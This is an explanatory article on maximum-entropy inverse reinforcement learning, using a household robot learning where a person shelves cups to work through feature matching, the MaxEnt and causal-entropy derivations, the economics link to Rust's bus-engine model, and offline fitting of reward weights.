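# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning for learning a person's preferences online from demonstrations

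## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) estimates what a person wants from a record of what they did. It assumes the person chooses among whole courses of action, with better ones exponentially more likely, and finds the definition of "better" that makes the record most probable. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method to model how taxi drivers choose their routes through Pittsburgh. Roboticists later applied it to robots that work alongside people. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) mentions a robot arm that infers which goal its operator is steering towards, and a robot that learns, from a push, to carry a coffee mug around a laptop instead of over it.

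### A cup and three ways to put it away

A person is holding a clean cup while a household robot stands by. The person can finish the job in three ways, which two yes-or-no measurements tell apart: whether the cup ends up on the lower shelf, and whether it ends up on the upper one. Such measurements, on which a person's preferences may depend, are called features.

| Course of action | Where the cup ends up | Features (lower shelf, upper shelf) |
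|---|---|---|
| A | Lower shelf | (1, 0) |
| B | Upper shelf | (0, 1) |
| C | Left on the counter | (0, 0) |

The robot's job is to put away the next cup the way this person would want. Nobody has told it which way that is.

The usual formal description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the person is, where the cup is) and a set of actions (reach, lift, put down). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A reward is a number attached to each state or action that measures how good it is. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The value of a policy is the total reward it produces on average, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

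Reinforcement learning starts from a decision process and its reward, and looks for the policy with the highest value. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner is given behaviour and must find a reward that would explain it. The demonstrator is the person who supplies the behaviour, and a demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions in which they do the task their own way.

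A reward function can be hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both could drive, but neither believed they could confidently put numbers on those trade-offs. They wrote that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

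A learner could also copy the demonstrator without inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning does this by training a model to map each state directly to the action that the demonstrator took there. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), compares the two approaches on a robot that learns to cross a city quickly. The copying robot learns to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the demonstrator never visited. A robot that has learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through either. Copying errors also compound, because each small mistake takes the robot further from the states that the demonstrations cover. A demonstrator can reduce this problem by labelling the states into which the robot strays, but that takes more of their time. A learned reward can also still be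 useful to a robot with a different body. A robot with a shorter arm cannot repeat the person's movement towards the upper shelf, but it can use the reward to plan its own.

Abbeel and Ng compared their IRL method with a learner that copied the demonstrator's actions. They used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, only a few of which carried any reward. The IRL method came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, while the copier needed far more. But the setup favored IRL, because the true reward depended on the features the method was given, the method already had the transition probabilities, and the copier acted at random in any state it had not seen.

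### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Suppose the person always puts the cup on the lower shelf. They may like both shelves but slightly prefer the lower one, or they may barely be able to reach the upper shelf and prefer the counter to it. Either preference makes the lower shelf the best choice. A reward of zero everywhere is also consistent with this behavior, because it makes every action equally good. The robot can ignore the difference between the two preferences until the lower shelf is full. The person would then want the cup on the upper shelf in the first case and on the counter in the second.

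Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They identified the large size of this set, which they called degeneracy, as a key difficulty. To choose among these rewards, they picked one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They also favoured rewards that are zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Such rules produce an answer efficiently, but they reflect the designer's preferences about rewards, and the demonstrations give no evidence that the demonstrator shares them. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still takes the non-uniqueness of the reward as its starting point.

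### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng got round the difficulty by giving up on finding the true reward. They kept an assumption that *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Ng and Russell, namely that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = θ · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and the reward weights θ are the numbers that fix how much each feature adds to the reward or takes from it. Averaging the total reward over everything that a policy π might lead to, one can pull the weights out of the sum:

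E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = θ · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = θ · μ(π)

A feature's count is the sum of its values along one course of action. The list μ(π) gives the average feature counts under policy π, with later steps discounted. No other property of the policy affects the policy's value.

It follows that a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without knowing what the demonstrator wants. Write μ* for the demonstrator's average counts, and suppose the learner finds a policy whose counts lie within a small distance ε of them. Then, for any weights of length at most 1,

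|θ · μ(π) − θ · μ*| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ*‖ ≤ ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the limit on the length of θ. In the kitchen, a robot that uses the lower shelf, the upper shelf and the counter as often as the person does will get the same reward as the person, whether the person likes or dislikes the upper shelf. But matching the person's performance includes matching their mistakes, so if they leave cups out because they are tired, the robot will leave cups out too. The guarantee also holds only for the kitchen as it was during the demonstrations. Once the lower shelf is full, the robot can no longer match the old counts and again needs to know why the person made those choices.

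Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a matching policy, starting from an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when no choice of weights gives a margin above ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a bounded number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only a little faster than the number of features. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, performance suffers roughly in proportion to the largest error. To match the feature counts closely, the learner may have to mix several policies from the list by picking one at random at the start, with set probabilities, and following it to the end.

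Abbeel and Ng also tried the algorithm on a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which ranged from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced every style. This judgment is qualitative, because there was no true reward to score the result against. The weights mostly made sense. For the careful style, collisions had a weight of −0.077 and the right-hand lane +0.032. For the style that aimed at other cars, collisions had a weight of +0.234. When the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all traffic, the middle lane had a weight of 0.813 and collisions 0.009, about what one would expect from someone who neither seeks nor avoids crashes. Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, since a different θ could produce the same driving.

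Matching leaves the behaviour open too. Imagine a table in the middle of the kitchen, so that the person can walk round either side of it to reach the lower shelf. Both walks have the features (1, 0). A robot that always goes left matches the person's counts, and so does one that always goes right, or one that alternates. Ziebart and colleagues raised this objection, and observed that it gets worse with imperfect demonstrators: when no single best policy reproduces their counts, the learner has to mix policies, and many different mixtures will do. (With only A, B and C to choose from, the problem does not arise. The average counts are then just the shares of cups that go to each shelf, and the counter gets the rest.)

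Their solution was the principle of maximum entropy, from statistical physics. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed that anyone assigning probabilities from partial knowledge should choose, among the distributions that agree with what they know, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. He described that choice as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If the learner knows only the average feature counts, the principle gives the two walks round the table equal probability, and in general it picks out a single distribution over courses of action, in which probability grows exponentially with reward. In the equations of both Ziebart and colleagues and Gammelli and colleagues, the distribution is over courses of action and there is one set of weights, so Gammelli and colleagues are imprecise when they introduce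 the result as a distribution over reward functions.

### Shallow rewards, learned before or during the task

A shallow reward model is a weighted sum of given features, as Abbeel and Ng assumed. It has no hidden layers, which a neural network uses to build its own features, so only the weights have to be learned. The cup example has two weights, one for each shelf. Course C has no features, so its reward is always zero, and each weight measures how much the person prefers that shelf to the counter. A negative weight measures how much they prefer the counter to that shelf.

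Ziebart and colleagues used just 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of turns of each kind, to model a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They could convert the learned weights into seconds of driving time. Each additional road segment on a route, for example, counted as 1.4 seconds of driving on top of its length, which penalises routes made of many short streets. A person can read a number like that and object to it, which isn't possible with a weight from the middle of a large neural network. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) accepts the tighter constraints of a weighted sum for the same reason, and because standard software for real-time motion control can use such a cost function directly.

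Speed probably matters most for a robot working beside a person. Newman and colleagues point out that people judge a robot partner partly by how long it stands idle, and that a large model needs a lot of computation to choose an action and to learn from one. A shallow model can update its weights between one cup and the next. It also has fewer weights, so a single observation can visibly change what the robot does.

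Someone has to choose the right features before the weights can be useful. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) identifies this as the weak point of fitting weights to a user's demonstrations. Newman and colleagues use the example of a person who wants blue objects on the bottom shelf. Two features that record only the shelf cannot express that preference, however many demonstrations with blue cups the robot sees. Abbeel and Ng noted that a separate feature for every state and action would allow any reward, but such a model loses the advantage of having few weights. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), Ng and Russell preferred to keep the sum linear for computational reasons and put the complexity into the features. Many researchers still do this. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the features may come from a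 human designer, a learning algorithm or a large language model, so a linear reward can be built on complex features.

A learner can set the weights offline or online. An offline fit estimates them once, from a fixed dataset of past demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights for 25 taxi drivers using about 1,850 of their recorded trips, and kept another 7,403 trips for testing. An online update changes the weights a little after each new demonstration, action or correction, without going back over the earlier data. A correction is a change that a person makes to what the machine is doing or has just done. Newman and colleagues argue that a machine which helps an individual needs online updates, because training on a population assumes that the new person resembles somebody in it, and because people's preferences can drift from one occasion to the next. The two methods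 are easy to combine. For example, a robot can arrive in a kitchen with weights learned from other households and start revising them as soon as it observes the new person.

Both procedures learn from what people do during the task. A robot can also ask people what they prefer. *Asking Smarter Questions* and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* both use a linear reward, but they ask the person to compare alternatives and fit the weights to the answers. In the second paper, each answer rules out a region of possible weights. Months of watching someone put cups on the lower shelf would not show whether they would prefer the upper shelf or the counter once the lower shelf is full. A robot could find out by asking before the shelf fills up, but it would have to interrupt the person. A demonstration takes no extra effort, since the person was going to put the cup away anyway.

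## How maximum entropy turns a reward into predicted behaviour

To predict what the person will do with the next cup, the robot needs a probability for each course of action they could take. The exponential formula of Ziebart and colleagues gives these probabilities, and it follows in a few lines from the principle of maximum entropy.

### From feature counts to probabilities

Write ζ for a course of action, f(ζ) for its feature counts, and f̃ for the average counts in the demonstrations. The unknowns are the probabilities P(ζ). The task is to maximise the entropy

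H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to two constraints:

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃  and  Σ P(ζ) = 1

The sums are over all courses of action, and log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one course is certain and is highest, at log n, when all n courses are equally likely.

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that acts as a price on breaking a constraint. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it on whole courses of action. Give each feature its own multiplier, collect these in a list θ, and use one more multiplier, λ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

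L = H(P) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(ζ) − 1)

At the maximum, a tiny change to any single P(ζ) leaves L where it was, so the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0

Solving for the probability gives P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) × exp(λ − 1). The second factor is the same for every course of action, and the probabilities sum to one only if it equals 1/Z(θ), where Z(θ) adds up exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all courses. So

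P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

The exponent θ · f(ζ) has the same form as the total reward of a course of action under a linear reward. The multipliers correspond to the reward weights, so both are written θ. However, if the person has put every cup on the lower shelf, no finite weights reproduce the counts exactly, because the formula gives every possible course of action a nonzero probability.

### What the formula predicts for the cup

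Suppose the weights are θ = (2, 1), so the lower shelf is worth 2 more than the counter and the upper shelf 1 more.

| Course of action | Reward θ · f | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lower shelf | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| B: upper shelf | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| C: counter | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

The third column adds up to Z = 11.11, and dividing each of its entries by Z gives the last column. Physicists call Z the partition function.

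When Ziebart and colleagues describe better plans as "exponentially more preferred", they mean that each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The lower shelf is 2.72 times as likely as the upper one and 7.39 times as likely as the counter. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, since adding 5 to all three rewards would multiply every entry in the third column, and Z, by the same number. With weights of (4, 2), the order of preference is unchanged, but the differences are larger, so the lower shelf's probability rises to 87%. The weights therefore combine how much the person cares with how consistently they act on it, and the temperature parameter describes this combination.

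The formula also removes some of the ambiguity that troubled Ng and Russell. A reward of zero everywhere made any behaviour optimal, but here it predicts that a third of the cups will go in each place, which a robot can check against the record. The robot can also start to distinguish a person who likes both shelves from one who can barely reach the upper one. If the second person has weights of (2, −1), they use the lower shelf 84% of the time, the counter 11% and the upper shelf 4%, while the first person's exceptions go mostly to the upper shelf. When the lower shelf is full, the first person will choose the upper shelf 73% of the time and the second only 27%. All the evidence about a person's second choice comes from the times they don't take their first, so it matters a lot what those exceptions mean.

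The derivation doesn't answer this question because it doesn't describe how a person decides. At θ = (2, 1), moving one percentage point of the cups from the counter to the lower shelf lowers the maximum entropy by about 0.02, which is the weight of 2 times 0.01. Mathematically, the weight is only this rate of change. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that one is "(somewhat) justified" in interpreting the multipliers as reward weights, because the resulting equations resemble those for planning with a reward.

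Maximum entropy can be justified as a method of prediction. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of −log p when an outcome they gave probability p occurs, and an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the known averages. Predicting with the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected penalty. This is a good reason for a robot to be cautious about a person it has only partly observed, but it doesn't show that the person is uncertain or careless.

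### Counting whole routes

The sum in Z covers every course of action, so the probability of each depends on all the others. The sum is easy to compute for three ways to put away a cup, but on a road network the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, and if trips have no time limit the sum may be infinite. For example, if someone pacing the kitchen chooses between two steps at every moment, each with a reward of −0.5, there are 2ⁿ walks of n steps. Each walk adds exp(−0.5n) to the sum, so together they add about 1.21ⁿ. This total grows with n, so the sum over all lengths is infinite, even though each long walk adds very little. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a fixed time limit or discounting keeps Z finite, and that the entropy-maximising weights must also give a finite Z if every demonstration ends after finitely many steps.

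A planner can avoid listing every route by working backwards from the destination. For each turning at a junction, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes to the destination that start with that turning. The probability of taking a turning is its sum divided by the total for all turnings at the junction.

Several earlier methods also gave each action a probability, but they valued an action by the best thing that could follow it:

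P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward for taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference between the action-based model and MaxEnt with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and then split, while route 3 has its own road. The best route along each road is equally good, so the action-based model gives each road 50% at A. It then splits the shared road's 50% evenly at the fork, which leaves routes 1 and 2 with 25% each and route 3 with 50%. MaxEnt gives each route a third, so it predicts that a driver takes the shared road two times in three.

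The action-based model's probabilities therefore depend on where the roads split, and the return trip from B to A can have different probabilities. The best policy may not even be the most probable. Researchers who model sequences of words call this problem label bias. It would mislead a robot that learns from these probabilities. If the driver used all three routes equally, an action-based learner would have to give route 3 a lower reward to explain why the driver didn't use it half the time. MaxEnt has the opposite weakness, because it counts two routes as two options however similar they are.

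On the taxi trips held back for testing, MaxEnt's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. MaxEnt's prediction overlapped with at least 90% of the actual route on 53.0% of trips, against 50.4% for the action-based model. These gains were small, but the difference in probabilities was larger. The average log probability of the driver's route was −6.85 for MaxEnt and −7.91 for the action-based model, so MaxEnt typically made the actual route almost three times as probable. Some of that difference may come from a shortcut in the computation, since Ziebart and colleagues fitted MaxEnt over a limited set of reasonably good routes, which leaves fewer routes to share the probability.

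### When actions have uncertain results

So far every action has had a definite result. When results depend on chance, the person chooses the actions but not the outcomes. In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying the formula by the probability of each chance event along the way:

P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z × (product of the transition probabilities along ζ)

They described it as an approximation that holds if chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. This was reasonable for their road network, where turning left always leads to the road on the left.

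An example from Gleave and Toyer, adapted here to the kitchen with their numbers, shows how the formula can fail. The person can carry the cup to the shelf, for a reward of 1, or throw it, which earns 1 if it lands and −100 if it smashes, with a 50% chance of each. Without discounting, carrying gets a weight of exp(1) = 2.72, a successful throw gets half of that, and a smashed cup gets practically nothing. After dividing by the total, the formula predicts carrying two times in three, a successful throw one time in three, and almost no smashed cups. No person could behave like that, because half of all throws would smash the cup. The formula treats a successful throw as something the person can choose, and subtracts only log 2 from its reward to account for the 50% chance. Since carrying takes longer, a strong enough discount makes the formula predict a successful throw more often than carrying.

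The mistake also distorts what a robot learns. A sensible person never throws cups, but a robot using this formula would predict frequent lucky throws. To explain their absence, it would have to infer that the person dislikes throwing itself.

Snoswell and colleagues call the original argument for this formula heuristic and give an exact one. They show that, among all distributions with the right feature counts, the formula gives the one closest to what the environment's chance events alone would produce. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The formula itself is unchanged, so it still gives the lucky throw a third of the probability.

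Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed what the learner maximises. The entropy of a whole course of action has two parts, one from the person's choices and one from the environment's chance events. Maximising the total rewards actions with unpredictable results, and throwing a cup is such an action. Causal entropy keeps only the part from the person's choices, and conditions each choice on what the person has seen so far:

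H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Maximising this, with the feature counts matched as before, leads to three linked equations. In Gleave and Toyer's version, with discount factor γ, they are:

Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward plus the average value of the state s′ that follows. V is the value of being in a state before choosing an action, and π is the predicted policy. A planner computes all three backwards from the last step. The equations are called the soft Bellman equations because replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with an ordinary maximum gives Bellman's equations for perfect planning.

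The average in the first equation corrects the throwing example. A throw is now worth the average of 1 and −100, or −49.5, and the predicted chance of a throw falls from a third to about 10⁻²². If every action has a certain outcome and the starting state is fixed, the equations reduce to the original formula, with Z = exp(V) at the start. For the cup, V = log 11.11 = 2.41, which is 0.41 more than the best option is worth. In the three-route example, two routes of reward r lie beyond the fork, so V there is r + log 2, and the model predicts that two-thirds of the drivers take the road leading to it. The soft equations also compute probabilities one action at a time, but they avoid label bias because each value includes all the branches that follow.

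Ziebart and colleagues also extended the worst-case guarantee to this setting, where the forecaster sees each outcome only after the action that led to it. Their earlier method for handling random outcomes lacks that guarantee.

### The same equations in economics

Economists had reached these equations some two decades earlier. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher could replace the engine for around $8,000 or keep it and risk a breakdown. Rust used ten years of records for 104 buses to infer the costs Zurcher seemed to be weighing, including the goodwill lost when a bus broke down. Rust called this the "inverse" of the usual problem of finding the best replacement rule.

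The best rule for a given set of costs is a mileage threshold, and Zurcher's decisions didn't follow one. In the company's records, engines went anywhere from under 85,000 to over 387,000 miles before replacement. As Shum points out in *Lecture notes* on the paper, a model in which the researcher sees everything Zurcher sees cannot explain why he would replace one engine at 20,000 miles and keep another with the same mileage. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also responded to things missing from the records, and modelled the value of an action as Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for those things. Zurcher sees ε(a) and always takes the action with the highest total value, but his choices look partly random to the researcher, who can't see it.

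If each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability of an action works out to be

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

where σ measures how widely the unseen part varies. Economists call this the multinomial logit, and computer scientists call it the softmax. With σ = 1 it is the policy from the soft Bellman equations, and the equations for Q and V agree as well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and call the two models "nearly isomorphic". "Dynamic discrete choice" is the economists' name for models of this kind.

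The match depends on assumptions that economists made largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel distribution restrictive, and explain that other natural choices, such as the normal distribution, would give no simple formula for the probabilities. The model also treats the unseen influences as independent from one decision to the next. A sore shoulder may lead someone to avoid the upper shelf ten times in a row, and the model would treat those choices as ten separate pieces of evidence about what they like.

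### Mistakes, variety or hidden reasons

Three different people could produce the same 67%, 24% and 9%. The first wants the cup on the lower shelf and sometimes makes mistakes. Gleave and Toyer interpret the randomness this way, saying that the entropy term lets the method treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Bayesian IRL, which infers a distribution over possible rewards, also treats the randomness as error, although it uses the action-based formula. The second person randomises on purpose, because they enjoy variety as well as caring where the cup goes. This is the literal meaning of adding entropy to the reward, but Rawat and Rust object that it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choices. The third, like Zurcher, has a good reason for every choice, such as the cup still being wet or being needed again in a minute, but the robot's features don't record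 it.

It matters who the person is once the robot takes over. It could put every cup on the lower shelf, or it could pick places at random in the person's own proportions. With θ = (2, 1), the average reward per cup to the person would be:

| Why the person's choices vary | Person chooses | Robot always uses the lower shelf | Robot copies the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
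| Taste for variety | 2.41 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| Reasons the robot can't see | 2.41 | 2.00 | 1.58 |

The weights alone give the person's choices an average reward of 1.58. The entropy of those choices is 0.83, and the two add up to V, 2.41. If the exceptions are mistakes, the 0.83 is worth nothing to the person, and a robot that avoids the mistakes does better than they do. If the person likes variety, the 0.83 is their enjoyment of it, which a robot can supply by picking at random, provided they enjoy it just as much when the robot picks. If the exceptions have hidden reasons, the 0.83 is the average benefit of responding to those reasons. A robot that copies the proportions then puts some cups on the counter, but not specifically the wet ones, and does worse than if it had always used the lower shelf. It matches the person's feature counts perfectly, but the guarantee that comes with matching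 covers only the reward that the features measure, which leaves out the benefit of responding to the hidden reasons.

The mistakes interpretation works well when the exceptions really are mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues ensured this in a simulation by adding noise to the actions of a helicopter controller that hovers optimally, which produced five imperfect flights. They learned a cost function from these flights and computed the best controller for it. On the true cost, that controller always did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. Rust, by contrast, had grounds to assume that Zurcher's exceptions had hidden reasons, because Zurcher had more than 20 years' experience and strong incentives in his job to decide well. A person tidying a kitchen at the end of the day might have a hidden reason for leaving a cup out, or might just be tired.

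An apparent mistake can also have a reason behind it. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Matejka and McKay in which finding out how good each option is takes effort, measured by entropy. Someone who decides sensibly how much attention to give then chooses by a softmax formula. They will sometimes put a cup in a place they would have rejected after more thought, but thinking longer wouldn't have been worth the effort. The model covers only a single choice, and Rawat and Rust note that a sequence of choices would also need an account of how the person's beliefs change along the way.

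The robot can treat θ as the person's complete preference about where the cup should go only if the exceptions are mistakes. For someone with hidden reasons, θ describes what they want on average over circumstances the robot can't observe, and on a particular evening they may want the cup on the counter. Moving it to the shelf would then go against their preference, even though the robot had estimated the weights correctly. More demonstrations described by the same two features won't separate these cases, because all three people produce the same proportions. The robot could record something new, such as whether the cup is wet. If that makes the exceptions predictable, the person had a reason for them. The robot could also put the cup on the shelf and see whether the person moves it back.

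## Fitting the reward weights to an offline dataset

We assumed weights of (2, 1) in the cup example. A real robot has to estimate the weights from what the person did. Offline fitting means searching for the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable.

### The gradient of the likelihood

For a single demonstration ζ, the log of the predicted probability is θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ). Averaging this over the whole dataset gives the log-likelihood:

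L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The fitted weights depend on the demonstrations only through their average feature counts, f̃. Someone who used the lower shelf all spring and the upper shelf all summer therefore gets the same weights as someone who alternated between them.

To find the best weights, differentiate. Z is a sum of exponentials, so the derivative of log Z with respect to one weight is Σ P(ζ) fₖ(ζ), the count of feature k that the model expects. The gradient is then

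∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or observed counts minus expected counts. If the person uses the lower shelf more often than the current weights predict, the gradient for that weight is positive and the fit raises it. At the maximum the two sets of counts agree, which is the constraint that the maximum-entropy derivation started from. Maximum entropy and maximum likelihood therefore lead to the same weights, at least when every action has a definite result.

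The second derivatives of L are the negatives of the variances and covariances of the feature counts under the model. L is therefore concave, so methods such as gradient ascent can approach its highest value without getting stuck at a lower local maximum.

### Ten cups

Suppose the person has put away ten cups: six on the lower shelf, three on the upper shelf and one left on the counter. The observed counts are f̃ = (0.6, 0.3). To match them, the model must make the lower shelf six times as likely as the counter and the upper shelf three times as likely. Since the counter has a reward of zero, exp(θ₁) = 6 and exp(θ₂) = 3, so

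θ = (ln 6, ln 3) = (1.79, 1.10)

Most problems have no such shortcut, and a computer has to approach the answer in steps. Newton's method, which adjusts each step for the curvature of L, needs three:

| Step | Weights | Predicted: lower, upper, counter | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 33%, 33%, 33% | (0.267, −0.033) |
| 1 | (1.50, 0.60) | 61%, 25%, 14% | (−0.014, 0.051) |
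| 2 | (1.75, 1.07) | 59%, 30%, 10% | (0.006, −0.002) |
| 3 | (1.79, 1.10) | 60%, 30%, 10% | (0.000, 0.000) |

Plain gradient ascent, which adds the gradient to the weights, is much slower. Its first step even lowers the upper shelf's weight, because the starting model predicts 33% of cups there and the person put 30%. Near the solution, each step removes only about 4% of the remaining error in the slowest direction. Snoswell and colleagues used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients instead of computing every second derivative.

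In the slow direction, both weights rise together, and the model predicts more cups on the shelves and fewer on the counter. The data also constrain this direction weakly, because the person left only one cup on the counter. If they had left two there and put five on the lower shelf, the weights would have been (0.92, 0.41). The usual large-sample formula gives standard errors of 1.08 and 1.15 for the original weights, but with only ten cups these are rough estimates.

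The fitted model reproduces the ten cups perfectly, but this is not evidence for the model, because two weights can reproduce any mix of the three places in which each occurs at least once. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that if the reward can take any value for each state and action, setting it to the log of the action's observed probability always gives a perfect fit. For the cup, that rule gives rewards of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, which are the fitted rewards minus 2.30. A good fit is evidence for the model only when a few weights have to account for a lot of behaviour.

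### Options the person never chose

If a person puts seven cups on the lower shelf, three on the counter and none on the upper shelf, the gradient for the upper shelf's weight is 0 − P(B), which is negative however low the weight already is. The likelihood keeps rising as the weight falls towards minus infinity, without ever reaching a maximum, and in the limit the robot predicts that this person would never use the upper shelf. Ten cups are too few to justify that prediction, because someone who uses the upper shelf for one cup in ten has a 35% chance of not using it for any of ten cups.

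The usual remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the likelihood. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², the fit stops where observed minus expected counts equal λθ. If λ = 0.01, the fitted weights are (0.89, −2.45), and the predicted chance of the upper shelf is 2.5%. If λ = 0.001, the upper shelf's weight is −4.25 and its chance is 0.4%. Both fits use the same cups, so the designer's choice of λ largely determines how strong a dislike of the upper shelf the robot infers.

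Another common penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, known as an ℓ1 penalty. For this person, the fit then stops when P(B) equals λ. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that justifies this penalty by showing that it amounts to matching each feature count only to within a margin, which can be wider for features whose averages are less certain. Both penalties pull the weights towards zero, which here means "no better or worse than the counter". A designer who used the lower shelf as the baseline would get different predictions from the same penalty.

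### Computing expected counts without listing every route

Each step of the fit requires the expected feature counts. If the robot divides the kitchen into a 10-by-10 grid of cells and records 20 moves, with five choices at each, there are up to 95 trillion routes. The forward-backward algorithm computes the counts by working through the cells instead of the routes.

For example, we can split the cup task into two decisions. The person first either leaves the cup on the counter or carries it to the cupboard, and at the cupboard they choose a shelf. We use the fitted weights (ln 6, ln 3).

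The backward pass starts at the end of the task. Each final state's value is its exponentiated reward: 6 for the lower shelf, 3 for the upper shelf and 1 for the counter. An earlier state's value is the sum of the values its actions lead to, multiplied by the exponential of any reward collected on the way. The cupboard's value is therefore 6 + 3 = 9, and the start's is 9 + 1 = 10, which is Z. An action's probability is its share of the total at that state. The person goes to the cupboard with probability 9/10 and, once there, picks the lower shelf with probability 6/9.

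The forward pass gives the start state a probability of 1 and divides it according to these choice probabilities. The cupboard receives 0.9 and the counter 0.1. The lower shelf receives 0.9 × 6/9 = 0.6, and the upper shelf 0.3. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing the results gives (0.6, 0.3), which equals the observed counts, so the gradient is zero. In a longer task, the algorithm repeats both passes for every time step and adds up the visits.

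Snoswell and colleagues report that one iteration takes on the order of |S|²|A|L operations, for |S| states, |A| actions and demonstrations of at most L steps. For the kitchen grid, that is about a million operations. If each action always leads to one particular cell, the passes can skip all the others, which reduces the number to about 10,000. Demonstrations of different lengths would normally make the number of operations grow with L², but they avoid this by adding a dummy state where finished demonstrations stay, without penalty, until the longest one ends. This made the fit about ten times faster on a 16-cell test problem and about a hundred times faster on a 64-cell one.

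To run these passes, the robot needs a list of all the states and actions, the features of each, the transition probabilities, and the starting state of each demonstration. If trips have different destinations, each destination needs its own backward pass. A long route can have a total reward such as −1000, and exp(−1000) becomes zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. Programs therefore store logarithms and compute the logarithm of a sum with the identity log Σ exp(xᵢ) = c + log Σ exp(xᵢ − c), where c is the largest xᵢ.

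Snoswell and colleagues found that the passes Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 and 2010 only approximate the expected counts, and the original authors confirmed this. The throwing example shows one source of error. The 2008 formula predicts almost no smashed cups, but the 2008 forward pass uses the real transition probabilities, so half of the predicted throws smash the cup. The resulting counts don't come from the distribution that the fit is supposed to match.

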